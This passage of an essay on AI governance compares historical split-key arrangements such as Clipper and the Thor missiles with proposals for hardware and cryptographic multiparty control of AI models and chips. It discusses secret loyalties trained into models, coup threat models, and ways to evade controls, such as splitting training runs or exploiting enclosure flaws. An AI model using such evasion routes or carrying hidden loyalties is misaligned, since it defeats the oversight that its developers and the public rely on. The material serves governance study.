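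AI evaluation might work the same way, with developers paying into a common fund and a public body assigning evaluators and sending a second team to repeat some tests. The money would be easy to collect because the sum would be small compared with the cost of training a model. Finding the evaluators would be harder. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms that could measure chimney smoke with a standard instrument, whereas only a handful of organizations can search a frontier model for hidden aims, and they disagree about how to do it. Random assignment might give a developer the least competent of them. The second team would also need access to the same model and training records as the first, and companies currently negotiate that access separately with each evaluator.

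Gujarat's auditors, like METR, only reported their findings. Their reports changed the plants' behaviour because the regulator reading them had the power to punish. If nobody has that power over an AI developer, a more truthful report may embarrass the company without stopping a release.

### The Clipper chip

Governments can provide that power and can also hold keys themselves. The United States tried a split key of this kind in the 1990s. In April 1993, the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls while letting the police listen with legal authorization. The administration hoped to offer good encryption to the public without losing the ability to wiretap.

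Each chip contained a serial number and its own 80-bit key. For every call, the two telephones agreed on a new key to scramble the conversation. The chip encrypted this call key with its own key, then sent the encrypted call key and its serial number in a short block of data called the Law Enforcement Access Field. Police who had recorded the call could read the serial number, request that chip's key, and use it to recover the call key and then the conversation.

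No single agency was supposed to have any chip's key. A machine split each key into two parts using a sound 2-of-2 scheme, in which both parts were needed to recover the key and either part alone revealed nothing. For example, if a four-bit key is 1011 and a random string is 0110, the first agency gets the random string and the second gets 1101, which has a 1 wherever the key and the random string differ. Comparing the two agencies' strings in the same way restores the key, but someone who has only one of them can't tell which of the sixteen possible keys is right.

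The difficulty was that both holders of the parts answered to the president. In February 1994, the administration chose the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department, and a division of the Treasury. The FBI, which would make many of the requests, also answered to the president, and the Treasury then included the Secret Service, which conducted its own wiretaps. Civil liberties groups objected that two government agencies would not resist a government intent on abuse, so the split offered no real protection against the danger they feared most.

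The procedure made the keyholders even more alike. A law enforcement agency certified to both that it had legal authorization for a wiretap, and each then released its part of the key without examining the evidence behind the request. A false certification could therefore fool both at once, just as a correctly coded launch order reaches every Minuteman crew.

The arrangement protected against a corrupt clerk in one agency. Judges still had to approve ordinary criminal wiretaps, but the keys worked even without that approval. If the courts had held one of the two parts, the police could not have used a key without a judge's cooperation. In July 1994, Vice President Al Gore conceded in a letter to Representative Maria Cantwell that a future system should allow private keyholders.

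Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, had found another problem that year. The access field had a 16-bit checksum, a number that let the receiving chip detect a false field. The checksum had only 65,536 possible values, so a user could try false fields until the chip accepted one, which took under an hour on average. The user could then make calls that the police could not decrypt. The public never adopted the chip anyway, and the government had abandoned it by 1996.

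Current proposals could easily repeat the first mistake. Suppose that releasing a powerful model required consent from the Commerce Department, the National Security Agency and the Department of Homeland Security. Because the three have different expertise, they might well catch one another's technical errors. But one president can dismiss the heads of all three, so the 3-of-3 rule would provide about as much protection as a 1-of-1 rule against a president who wanted to misuse the model.

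### Keeping a small group from seizing power

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that this danger will grow as AI improves. Someone who wants to seize a country has always needed soldiers to fight and officials to administer, and many of them may refuse. If AI systems could do this work, a small group would no longer need the soldiers and officials to cooperate. The group could come from a government, an army or an AI company.

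Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identify three ways one person or a small group could use AI to seize power. A head of state might have military or government AI systems built to obey him instead of the law. Someone at an AI company might train a secret loyalty into a model, and that loyalty could pass undetected to later models it helps to build. Or a few people might have sole access to systems far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons, and use them before others could respond.

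A simple calculation supports part of this argument. If a plot needs 20 officers and each has an independent 80% chance of agreeing, all 20 will agree only about 1% of the time. If the officers are replaced with 20 copies of one AI model that has an 80% chance of obeying such an order, the copies will nearly always decide alike, so all 20 will obey almost 80% of the time. The 1% figure is too low for real officers, because they influence one another and the first few to join make the rest more likely to follow. But people with separate consciences are still much more independent than copies of one model.

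The proposed remedies spread control in several ways. Developers would train models to refuse to help with a coup and publish the rules that models follow. Outside experts would examine models for secret loyalties. Several people would have to approve sensitive uses of the most capable systems, with records that others could inspect. More than one institution would have access to those systems. Governments would avoid letting any one person control a large share of their military AI.

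One objection is that spreading advanced AI makes it easier for terrorists or foreign spies to obtain. This is true if every institution receives its own copy of the weights. If five institutions each have an independent 1% chance per year of losing their copy, the chance that at least one copy escapes in a given year is 4.9%. The objection is much weaker if the five share control over one copy and several must consent to each sensitive use. They could also use the model through a monitored service. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar are concerned about exclusive control, which a country can reduce without handing out the weights.

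A second objection is that a state that needs several parties' consent might fall behind a rival whose ruler can act alone, and might then lose more freedom to that rival than it risked losing at home. How serious this risk is depends on how many acts need joint consent. Training a model to obey particular people, or putting one in command of weapons, is rare enough that a few days' review should cause little overall delay, but requiring three signatures for every experiment would slow work a great deal.

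Sceptics can also question the premise. Coups depend heavily on what soldiers believe, as Naunihal Singh argued in his study of military coups, *Seizing Power* (2014), because soldiers tend to join the side they expect to win. If an AI system can plan a takeover but cannot occupy a capital, soldiers can still stop it. The danger that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe therefore depends largely on future systems and on how quickly armed forces automate. That makes the risk uncertain, but waiting has a drawback, because leaders will probably accept limits more readily before they know whom the limits will restrain.

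The hardest objection to answer is that someone has to define a coup before models can refuse to help with one, and in a constitutional crisis each side usually accuses the other of attempting one. A government's models might refuse to help it put down a real insurrection. Whoever writes the definition would gain some power over every institution that relies on the model. At present that would be the developer, often run by the same chief executive whom the other approvals are supposed to restrain. Several independent bodies could approve the definition instead, and a government could buy models from more than one developer so that no single definition governed them all. It would then have to decide what to do when the models disagreed.

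## AI models and chips that run only with several parties' consent

A developer that promises to seek consent before using a model can break the promise, because it has the complete weights and the machines to run them. The auditor or government it bypassed could respond only after finding out. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to make models and chips that do not work without consent. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) uses the term "shared model governance" for arrangements in which a model can be trained or used only if all the parties agree.

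In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), Andrew Critch and David Krueger described one reason to require several parties' consent. Suppose the Alpha Institute worries about the risks its rival, the Beta Institute, might take with a new AI system. Alpha could give Beta some control over how Alpha uses the technology, in exchange for similar control over Beta's use. Each would be a keyholder for the other's system, and neither would have to be cautious alone while its rival raced ahead.

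### Splitting the weights

A neural network is a series of layers, each of which combines the numbers it receives with its own weights and passes the results to the next. Two parties can share a model by dividing its layers, with a developer holding the first half and a regulator the second. To answer a question, the developer runs its layers and sends the intermediate numbers to the regulator's computer, which finishes the calculation. They repeat this for each token (a word or part of a word) in the answer. Either party can stop the model by disconnecting its computer.

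The method is fast enough to use. Petals, a project that spreads a model's layers across volunteers' computers, reported in 2022 that it could run BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights, at about one token per second over the internet. Two data centres with a good connection should be considerably faster.

A model split between parties is much less secure than a split key, because a thief who has half of the weights may be able to retrain the rest. In *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting*, Martic, Leike and colleagues (2018) measured how much training this would take if the thief also had the training data or simulator. They removed parts of networks that recognized images, played Atari games or acted in a simulated 3D world. The missing parts were harder to restore in the networks that had learned to act, because the thief had no record of the trained network's behaviour.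 The kind of layer removed and its position mattered more than the number of weights in it, so the protection may differ greatly between two halves of the same size.

Martic and colleagues thought splitting a model among several parties might be feasible where training is very expensive. But even then, the missing part may be cheap to restore. If a model cost $500 million to train and a thief with half of it could restore the rest with 5% of the original training, the thief would save $475 million.

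Splitting the weights also works badly with any rule short of unanimity. Under a 3-of-5 rule, any three holders together must have all the weights, while any two must be missing some. That takes ten pieces, one for each pair of holders, with each piece going to the three holders outside that pair. Two dishonest holders would then have nine of the ten pieces, or 90% of the model if the pieces are equal in size.

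### Computing with weights that nobody can read

Secure multi-party computation avoids this weakness by splitting every weight into random-looking shares, much as threshold cryptography splits a key. Suppose a weight of 7 is split into shares of 3 and 4, one for each party. Neither party needs to know the weight to multiply it by an input of 5. The first calculates 15 and the second 20, which add up to the right answer, 35. (Real systems use remainders, as Shamir's method does.)

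Multiplying two numbers that are both split is harder. If the numbers are a₁ + a₂ and b₁ + b₂, their product includes a₁ × b₂, and no party has both of those shares. The parties have to exchange messages to calculate that term without revealing their shares. A language model performs billions of multiplications per token, as well as other operations that are even harder to split.

In *PUMA* (2023), Dong, Lu and colleagues ran LLaMA-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, across three servers in this way. Each token took about five minutes. An ordinary graphics chip produces dozens of tokens per second from the same model, so this was roughly ten thousand times slower, and a 500-token answer would have taken almost two days. Later systems have produced a token in under a minute with models of similar size, but the leading models are far larger.

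Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers and get an encrypted result. The parties could encrypt a model's weights under a key they hold jointly. Anyone with the encrypted file, including a thief, could then run the model, but could read its answers only if enough of the keyholders helped.

This protection is also slow. *THOR* (2024), by Moon and colleagues, took ten minutes on one graphics chip to process 128 tokens with BERT-base, a small language model (110 million weights) that normally does this in a fraction of a second. The test encrypted the user's text but not the weights, and encrypting both would probably have taken longer.

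### Sealed hardware and locked models

The practical option at present is a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a chip designed so that even the chip's owner cannot read its contents. The weights stay encrypted in storage, and several parties hold shares of the decryption key. Before the model can run, the chip produces a signed statement identifying the program it has loaded. Each keyholder checks the statement and, if satisfied, sends their share through an encrypted channel into the sealed area. The chip reassembles the key there, decrypts the weights and runs the approved program.

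Once the weights are decrypted, the chip runs at nearly full speed. Zhu, Yin and colleagues measured a slowdown below 7% for typical language model queries and close to zero for the largest models they tested (*Confidential Computing on NVIDIA H100 GPU*, 2024).

| Method | What each party holds | Measured speed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting the layers | Part of the weights, in readable form | About 1 token per second, 176 billion weights | A thief can retrain the missing part |
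| Multi-party computation | Random-looking shares of every weight | About 5 minutes per token, 7 billion weights | Too slow for large models |
| Homomorphic encryption | A share of the decryption key | 10 minutes for 128 tokens, 110 million weights | Slower still |
| Sealed hardware | A share of the decryption key | Less than 7% slower, on one chip | Everyone relies on one chip design |

The fast method therefore has the most serious common cause of failure. If five keyholders rely on a chip's statement, and a design flaw lets the chip's owner read the sealed area, all five will release their shares to a thief. Such flaws are common. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists several attacks on SGX, Intel's best-known version, including Foreshadow, Plundervolt and SGAxe. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips, and the paper also reports that the sealed areas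 on Nvidia's graphics chips did not yet support jobs spread over several chips, though Nvidia had indicated that a later generation would.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes a related idea, model locking, in its plan for a worldwide "Compute Pause Button". A locked model stays encrypted and runs only on hardware that obtains the decryption key, which can require several parties' consent. Locking has to start early to be useful. If the developer encrypts the model only after training it, an engineer may already have an unlocked copy, which will run on any suitable machine. Preventing this requires control over the chips that do the training.

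### A start switch for training runs

Sastry and colleagues proposed a multiparty start switch for large training runs. The developer would first submit the job to a group of keyholders, and the chips would run it only if it carried all the required signatures. They compare the switch to the permissive action links on nuclear weapons, which also put the lock inside the device.

However, a training run is much harder to recognize than a bomb. Suppose the switch applies to runs of more than 10²⁶ calculations. A developer could divide such a run into twenty smaller ones, each starting from the weights that the previous one saved, and none would need a signature. The chips would therefore have to keep a trustworthy record of how much computation had already gone into any weights they loaded.

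Another weakness is that the keyholders would consent before the model exists, when they know least about what it will be able to do. If the training run produced something alarming in its third month, they would already have authorized the whole run. They could divide the run into stages and require new signatures for each, but a developer with thousands of expensive chips sitting idle would press them to sign quickly.

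### Three signatures a week

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed in *d/acc* (2025) that industrial AI hardware contain a trusted chip that would let it keep running only if it received weekly signatures from all three of a set of major international bodies, at least one of them unconnected to any military. Buterin wanted the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment, to give people time to prepare. He called this a soft pause and would turn to it only if legal liability for harm seemed too weak.

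The same signatures would work for every device, so nobody could authorize one data centre without authorizing all the others. This would make it hard to exempt a favoured company or an army. Buterin thought militaries were the most likely source of a catastrophe, and he expected ordinary laws to exempt them. The hardware could also require proof that the signatures had appeared on a public blockchain, so the three bodies could not secretly keep a hidden facility running.

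This uniformity also means that the three bodies could stop one laboratory from doing something dangerous only by stopping everyone, including hospitals that relied on AI in industrial data centres. They would probably hesitate, and a laboratory that expected this would have less reason to act safely.

The hardware could also stop by accident, because a missing signature counts as a refusal. Suppose each of the three bodies independently misses one weekly deadline in a thousand. The chance of at least one accidental worldwide stoppage in a year is then about 14%. A 2-of-3 rule would reduce it to about one in 6,400, but two bodies could then keep the hardware running over the third's objection. The designers could instead make each set of signatures valid for a month and still collect new ones weekly. A single missed deadline would then not stop the hardware, but a deliberate pause would take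 up to a month to begin.

Buterin acknowledged that his proposal was only a stopgap. It deliberately excluded laptops, and he expected that a laptop will probably be able to do in five years whatever a supercomputer can do today.

### The guarantee processor

Buterin's trusted chip would have one function, but a more ambitious proposal would let the parties change what their consent governs. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) introduces a three-part study of these devices, called flexHEGs, that Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned. The original concept came from co-author David "davidad" Dalrymple.

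A flexHEG adds two components to an AI chip. The first is a guarantee processor, a small general-purpose computer that all data entering or leaving the AI chip must pass through. It can count calculations, encrypt data and sign statements about what the chip has done. Guarantee processors on different chips can combine their records, so a developer could prove that training a model took less than an agreed amount of computation without revealing the exact amount or anything about the model's design.

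The second component is a tamper-proof enclosure around both processors and their memory. If sensors detect someone trying to open it, the device erases its secrets, including the private key it uses to sign statements. It could also permanently disable the AI chip by burning out many microscopic fuses on it. The tamper response would be separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

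A guarantee processor could also enforce rules, such as halting any training run above a certain size unless the developer had a licence or the model had passed a safety test. It could encrypt a finished model before any unprotected copy existed, so that only other approved devices could decrypt it. Because it would track computation across runs, it could count the twenty small runs in the earlier example as one.

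The device cannot enforce some rules. Petrie and colleagues say it cannot distinguish finding weaknesses in software to repair them from finding them to exploit them, because the model performs the same calculations in both cases. They also expect determined groups to find some chips without the mechanism, so it would govern only the largest projects.

The same flexHEG enclosure and processor could divide authority widely or give one government control over everyone's chips, depending on who has the power to set the rules. That power could belong to the chip's owner alone or to a group of states.

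### Changing the rules

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes how several states could share the power to set the rules. During assembly, the manufacturer would store in each guarantee processor the public keys of a small group of approvers, probably major states or blocs. The processor would accept new rules only if every approver had signed them.

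Each set of rules would expire, perhaps after three months, according to a clock in the device, and a chip without current rules would lock. Without this expiry, a state could agree to stricter rules but leave its own chips on the old ones, or everyone could keep running software with a known security flaw. Early versions might expire after only a month so that engineers could fix mistakes quickly.

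Expiry alone would let any approving state shut down the world's AI chips by refusing to sign, which would be especially dangerous if that state had secretly found a way to free its own chips from the rules. Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest letting a smaller number of approvers extend the existing rules when they can't all agree on new ones. The table shows the effect with five approvers.

| Decision | Signatures needed | Refusals that block it |
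|---|---|---|
| Adopt new rules | 5 | 1 |
| Extend the old rules, if a majority is required | 3 | 3 |
| Extend the old rules, if one approver is enough | 1 | 5 |

The option in the last row seems safest against a shutdown, but it makes cheating easier. If five states agreed on stricter rules, one could secretly sign an extension of the old rules and keep using them in some of its data centres. Chips could report which rules they were running, but the state might claim that those chips had been lost in transit. Another remedy would be to keep each approver's signing key inside a guarantee processor that numbered every signature and could not produce two that conflicted. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to future research.

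Unanimity makes abusive rules hard to pass, since every approver would have to agree to them. It also lets the approver most tolerant of risk limit how strict the rules can be. The old rules stay in force until all approvers agree to change them, so if the first set is too lax, one state that is satisfied with it can block stricter rules.

Requiring only a supermajority would prevent this. Suppose the states have 20 votes between them and new rules need 15. A state with six votes could block a change alone, but if a state had only five, the others could outvote it and adopt rules that slow down a type of chip used mainly by that state. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on enough votes for a veto, which would bring the system back close to unanimity.

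They consider two ways to make losing a vote more tolerable. One is a baseline set of rules, which they compare to a bill of rights, that would stay in force whatever the approvers did. Under these rules, small clusters with slow connections could run anything, and a model once confirmed as safe could be used forever. A chip whose rules had expired would fall back to this baseline instead of locking. The baseline would be technically hard to build into early versions, and a major power would still object to losing its most advanced research.

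The other is a ratchet, under which rules could only become more permissive. The easiest way to build one is to make updates optional, since owners would install only the ones that gave them more freedom. A ratchet would suit a world that had just had a serious AI accident. States could ban all large computations on the new chips and then permit them type by type as evidence of their safety accumulated. But if states discovered a new danger, they could not tighten the rules, and owners would not have to install security fixes.

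Licences for individual devices could use the opposite threshold from Buterin's. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a licence from any one of several major states could be enough to keep a device running, so it would be disabled only if all of them refused. This would protect owners well against a vindictive government, but a single careless or bribed government could license a dangerous project.

### Processors from rival blocs

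All these voting rules depend on the guarantee processor obeying them. If one country designed it, that country could include a back door, a hidden way to bypass the other approvers' signatures. To guard against this, states could examine an existing design together, or create a new one together and justify every choice to each other. Aarne and Petrie also describe an arrangement for states that don't trust each other enough to do either.

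Each of two rival blocs would build its own guarantee processor to the same specification, and every device would contain both. All data would pass through both processors, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. A back door in one would be useless because the other would not produce the same improper output. Countries outside the blocs could also trust the device unless they expected the rivals to conspire. This redundancy might raise the cost of the security measures from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost.

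Bloc A could build the enclosures for the chips that bloc B uses, and B could build those for A's. Each would want its enclosures to be as strong as possible, because its rival would be the one trying to open them. The same exchange would not work for guarantee processors, because if A built the processors for B's chips, it could hide a flaw in the licensing mechanism and use it to restrict B's chips.

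Paired processors come closer to independence than most arrangements in AI governance, because the two builders have different governments, employers and interests, and each would gain from exposing the other. Sabotage should therefore be very unlikely to make both fail together.

Separate design teams can still make the same honest mistakes, as the experiments with separately written programs showed. Requiring the processors' outputs to match would also make their designs more alike, much as it did with the programs written in Los Angeles. If each processor had a 1% chance of containing an exploitable flaw, the chance that both did would be 0.01% if the flaws arose independently, and about 0.11% with a beta factor of 10%.

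### What the two blocs would still share

The device needs a mechanism to compare the two processors' outputs. Whoever controls that mechanism can make it ignore a mismatch or count one processor's output as both. If the mechanism also had a 1% chance of an exploitable flaw, the device would be no safer than one with a single processor. A comparison circuit can be much simpler than a processor, so engineers could probably check it far more thoroughly. Both blocs would still have to trust the same circuit.

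The comparison mechanism would also need an enclosure that both sides trusted. Aarne and Petrie suggest using two enclosures from different blocs, one inside the other, so that a thief would have to defeat both. This would increase wrongful blocks. If each enclosure mistakenly detected an intrusion in 1% of devices a year, the nested pair would destroy the secrets in about 2%.

A faulty specification would make both processors insecure, even if the blocs followed it perfectly. Some cryptographers suspect that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened Dual_EC_DRBG, a published standard for generating random numbers. Two processors built to such a standard would have the same weakness, and comparing their outputs would not reveal it. The processors would probably also need to use the same source of random numbers, because their encrypted outputs could not match otherwise.

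Ansari notes that TSMC, Samsung and Intel dominate the manufacture of advanced chips. Each bloc could perhaps make its own guarantee processors with older equipment, but the AI chips those processors guard would still come from very few plants. Aarne and Petrie propose putting representatives of every major bloc on site, locking the machines to the approved design, and sending finished processors to randomly chosen testing centres. Customers would receive a random selection of devices, so a saboteur could not arrange to buy a particular batch.

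Inspectors would also take perhaps one device in a thousand and examine it closely. If a saboteur added 1,000 altered devices, the inspectors would have a 63% chance of picking at least one. With ten altered devices, the chance falls to 1%. Sampling therefore protects fairly well against a secret training programme, which needs many chips, but hardly at all against the theft of a model, since Aarne and Petrie point out that one compromised device may be enough for that.

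The most worrying shared failure would be a software flaw that let one state free all its chips at once while its rivals remained bound by the rules. That state could then refuse to sign any change to the rules. Aarne and Petrie think fear of this might make hardware-enforced rules unacceptable to major states. They see an advantage in using flexHEGs only to verify what others are doing, because a state that caught a rival cheating could respond immediately with its own unrestricted chips.

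### How close any of this is

No one could install such a system in 2026. Ansari, an engineer at the University of Chester, assessed 20 ways to govern AI through hardware and rated each on a four-step scale from deployable now to speculative. He rated multiparty control of training runs speculative. He found no prototype, and no settled answer to who would manage the keys, who would choose the signatories or what would happen if a signatory did not respond.

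FlexHEGs received a rating one step better, "requires R&D". Their components resemble features that commercial chips already have. Nvidia's H100 chips, for example, can check that their internal software carries a valid signature and prove to an outsider what they are running. But engineers designed these features to protect customers from one another in shared data centres, and a government with physical possession of the chips is a far stronger opponent.

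Ansari also calls the guarantee processor a single point of failure, and compares it with an earlier design by Petrie. That design scatters thousands of tiny security blocks across the AI chip, each controlling a piece of logic that the chip needs. Ten thousand blocks of about 40,000 transistors each would occupy less than 1% of an H100, and someone attacking the chip physically would have to disable them throughout it. But the blocks share one circuit design, so an attacker who found a flaw in how a block checks signatures could use it against all of them.

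Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop controls of this kind, and another four years to get them into enough of the world's chips. If work had begun in earnest at the end of 2026, the controls would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. He warns that chip manufacturing may spread to more countries in the meantime, which would make it easier to produce chips without the controls. Al Ramiah and colleagues are more hopeful. They argue that credible mechanisms already exist, though they concede that some of those requiring new hardware are not ready.

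Physical inspection of data centres is already possible. Ansari thinks hardware designers should similarly aim to ensure that tampering leaves evidence inspectors can find, instead of trying to make tampering impossible. This seems sensible for detecting a forbidden training run, which takes months. It would do little against the theft of a model's weights, because they could be copied before inspectors arrived.

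### Nvidia's objection

Nvidia, which designs most of the world's AI chips, opposes building kill switches into them. In August 2025, its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* that such features create single points of failure and would help hackers and hostile governments. He cited the Clipper chip as a lesson the industry had already learned. At the time, American legislators were considering location checks for exported chips, and Chinese regulators had just summoned Nvidia over suspected back doors in its H20 chip. Nvidia had an obvious commercial interest in reassuring its customers, but its argument could still be right.

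Supporters of multiparty control can reply that they would divide the power to use the switch. If several approvers had to consent, a hacker who stole one approver's key could not disable anything. This answers the parts of the objection about stolen keys and abusive governments. Ansari considers the concentration of that power the main political obstacle to remote disablement, and notes that nobody has designed a shared version in detail.

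They can also point out that AI chips already have a central weakness. The chips run internal software that accepts updates carrying the manufacturer's signature. Someone who stole Nvidia's signing key, or a government that forced the company to use it, might be able to disable or subvert many chips. Requiring several independent parties to sign every update would make this arrangement safer but would slow urgent repairs.

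Another difference is that Reber was concerned about hidden controls, whereas Petrie and colleagues want the whole flexHEG design to be public so that anyone can look for flaws. A chip that loses authorization need not stop working entirely. Ansari describes a RAND proposal under which a chip with an expired licence would drop to 1% of its normal performance. That would halt most serious work but leave the owner with a working machine while the parties sorted out a mistake.

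None of these replies addresses a flaw in the mechanism itself. If every AI chip contains the same licensing circuit, an attacker who learns how to make it reject valid signatures can stop all the chips without any approver's key. The damage would grow with the number of chips that had the circuit and the number of essential services that depended on them. Buterin's rule that all devices stop together would maximize the damage from such an attack.

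If half of the world's chips used one mechanism and the other half used an unrelated one, an attack of this kind would work on at most half of them. But if the developer kept copies of a model on both kinds of chip, an attacker could steal it by exploiting a flaw in either. The same is true of a key copied onto two makes of device.

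## Dividing authority between states

Rival states are attractive keyholders for dangerous AI partly because a chief executive or president who can dismiss colleagues or agency heads for withholding consent cannot dismiss a foreign government. Rival states should also rarely fail together, because they have separate armies, courts and intelligence services, and each gains from exposing the other's mistakes.

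Two states with opposed interests can jointly approve fewer dangerous requests than they would if their errors were independent. Suppose that each state would wrongly approve 5% of dangerous requests. If their errors were independent, they would both approve 0.25% of them. But a request that one state wrongly favours often threatens the other, which will then examine it with unusual care. If the second state approved only 1% of the requests that the first had wrongly approved, they would both approve 0.05% of dangerous requests.

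Rivalry also causes good proposals to be blocked. If two states must both approve a proposal and each refuses 30% of good ones, 30% fail when the states refuse the same proposals, 51% when they refuse independently, and 60% when they never refuse the same one. Rival states are probably closer to the last case, because a proposal that pleases one often worries the other.

### Two keys for the Thor missiles

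The best-documented case of two states each holding a key involved close allies, the United States and Britain. Under an agreement of February 1958, the United States stationed 60 Thor missiles in England, and the last of them stayed until August 1963. Each had a range of 1,500 miles and carried a warhead about a hundred times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Royal Air Force crews operated the missiles, while American officers controlled the warheads.

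The British government wanted a visible role in controlling the missiles because the Labour opposition was attacking it over American nuclear operations on British soil. Twigge and Scott (2000), in *The Other Other Missiles of October*, quote a British request for wording that would "at least appear to give the UK some physical control". The resulting 2-of-2 rule required a British officer's key to start the launch sequence and an American officer's key to arm the warhead.

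The two officers also received their orders separately. The American order came from Strategic Air Command through an American headquarters in Britain, and the British order came from the Air Ministry through Bomber Command. A forged order in one chain would not have been enough for an armed launch. A Minuteman crew has less protection against a forged order, because both officers check the same message from the same president.

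The equipment did not always enforce the two-key rule. In 1960, a British launch officer accidentally armed a missile by leaning on the American keyway, and engineers then corrected the fault in every missile. Another launch officer recalled that finding ways around the two-key system was "a game we all played", apparently to identify weaknesses rather than exploit them.

Attaching the warheads to the missiles created a more serious weakness. Planners had first intended to store them separately, so preparing a missile would have taken 57 hours if its warhead was at Lakenheath, an airbase in Suffolk, or 24 hours if it was at one of the main missile bases. But British intelligence expected only 24 hours' warning of a heavy Soviet attack. In May 1960, the allies decided to keep the warheads attached, which cut the time to 15 minutes.

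The Pentagon had assured Congress that the warheads would remain in American custody, separate from the missiles. A memorandum to Secretary of State Christian Herter pointed out that once the warheads were attached, the only real American control was one of the firing keys. Britain had the other, so it could claim exclusive custody as plausibly as the United States could.

Under the original plan, a British commander who wanted to fire without American consent would have had to seize a guarded store and then spend a day or more preparing the missiles, which would have given Washington time to react. After the change, he would have had to get past one American at each launch site. Thor never received coded locks. Twigge and Scott think it "perhaps not impossible" that British crews could have armed their missiles in a crisis, though they found no suggestion that any crew considered it. They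 think it virtually inconceivable that the lone American could have overridden the British.

The keys also controlled only the launch. During the Cuban missile crisis, Air Marshal Kenneth Cross, the head of Bomber Command, readied 59 of the 60 missiles, apparently without consulting the American authorities. American officers in Britain would have known, but Sagan found no indication that leaders in Washington did. An agreement requiring two states' consent to release an AI model could leave a similar gap, because each state could still train its own model and have it ready for use.

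### Consent without custody

A state can have a right of legal consent, meaning it must be asked before another state uses a weapon, without having physical custody of that weapon. Britain had a key to the Thor missiles but none to the American bombers on its airfields. *A matter of joint decision* (Jones, 2024) describes the Murphy–Dean Agreement of June 1958, which set out how the two governments would consult before using American nuclear forces based in Britain. Later leaders updated and reaffirmed the agreement, but for the bombers it depended on the president keeping his word.

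The Cuban missile crisis showed that a promise of consultation might mean little. President Kennedy told Prime Minister Harold Macmillan that he would telephone before doing anything drastic. Harold Caccia, the senior official at the Foreign Office, warned that this did not mean the United States would consult Britain, because he expected Kennedy to decide before calling.

NATO's present arrangements give the host states less control than Britain had over Thor. Six states host American nuclear bombs, according to the blogger walberque. NATO describes American control and custody of the bombs as "absolute", and several allies contribute aircraft that can carry them. Under NATO's published procedure, a nuclear mission needs approval from the alliance's Nuclear Planning Group and authorization from the American president and the British prime minister. An ally cannot arm a bomb without American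 codes. It can refuse to send its own aircraft, but the president could use American aircraft instead, so the ally cannot veto the use of the bombs.

Custody can also shift without anyone's consent. When part of the Turkish military attempted a coup on 15 July 2016, Incirlik airbase in southern Turkey held about 50 American nuclear bombs, according to outside estimates. The Turkish authorities closed the airspace around the base, cut off its outside electricity for about a week, and arrested its Turkish commander on suspicion of helping the plotters. Nobody is known to have tried to reach the bombs, which were in underground vaults under American guard. But the episode alarmed many analysts, because a hostile host country could have besieged the guards, and the nearest American reinforcements would have had to get permission to use Turkish airspace or fight their way in.

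The bombs' coded locks would have prevented quick use. They would have been less effective against a state that had months to take a bomb apart and rebuild it, or to reuse the nuclear material. A key held in Washington therefore provides a delay, and its value depends on what the owner can do in that time.

The same problem is worse for AI weights. If ten states had to approve each use of a model but the only data centre was in one of them, that state's soldiers could seize the building. If they extracted the weights from the running chips, the other states could not recover the copies by retaking the building.

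### Plants spread among nations

In 1946, some American planners started from the risk of seizure. Dean Acheson, then under secretary of state, led a committee on the international control of atomic energy. David Lilienthal, head of a large public power authority, chaired its advisers, who included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. Their report proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and thorium and run every activity that could lead directly to a bomb. Nations could pursue safer activities, such as research with small reactors, under licence.

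The advisers did not trust inspection alone. If nations kept their own enrichment plants, inspectors would have to judge whether each legal plant was secretly serving a weapons programme. If the authority alone could run such plants, any national plant would be a violation, whatever its stated purpose.

The authority's plants still had to be located in some country. The report therefore proposed spreading plants and stockpiles among nations so that a government that seized those on its territory would gain no decisive lead. The seizure would give the other nations an unmistakable warning, and they could begin making weapons too, using similar plants within their own borders. Because this protection depended on where the plants were, it would work even if the authority's rules had collapsed.

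The plan has some appeal for AI, but states would start from unequal positions. The United States, which had all the atomic bombs in 1946, now has most of the world's AI computing power. If an international authority took over the large clusters without moving them, the American government could seize those on its territory and still have most of the world's capacity. Balancing capacity between states would require moving chips abroad or building many more elsewhere. Other states would have to trust the United States during the move, and the United States would have to accept losing its lead.

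Copying makes the balance even harder to maintain. A nation that seized a data centre with a finished model could use the model the same day, whereas one that seized an enrichment plant in 1946 would have needed many months to make bombs, giving the others time to respond.

### Why the Baruch Plan failed

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal to the United Nations. On 14 June 1946, Baruch offered a version of the Acheson–Lilienthal plan that added swift and certain punishment for violators, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto.

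Without the addition, the Soviet Union could have built a secret bomb and vetoed its own punishment, so the agreement would have restrained only states without a veto. But most members of the United Nations then leaned towards the United States, and giving up the veto would have made Soviet security depend on votes that Moscow expected to lose. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, insisted on keeping the veto and proposed that states first ban and destroy existing weapons, all of which were American. Under the American plan, the United States would have kept those weapons until controls were working.

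On 30 December, the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. No plan could work without the Soviet Union, and the proposal stalled.

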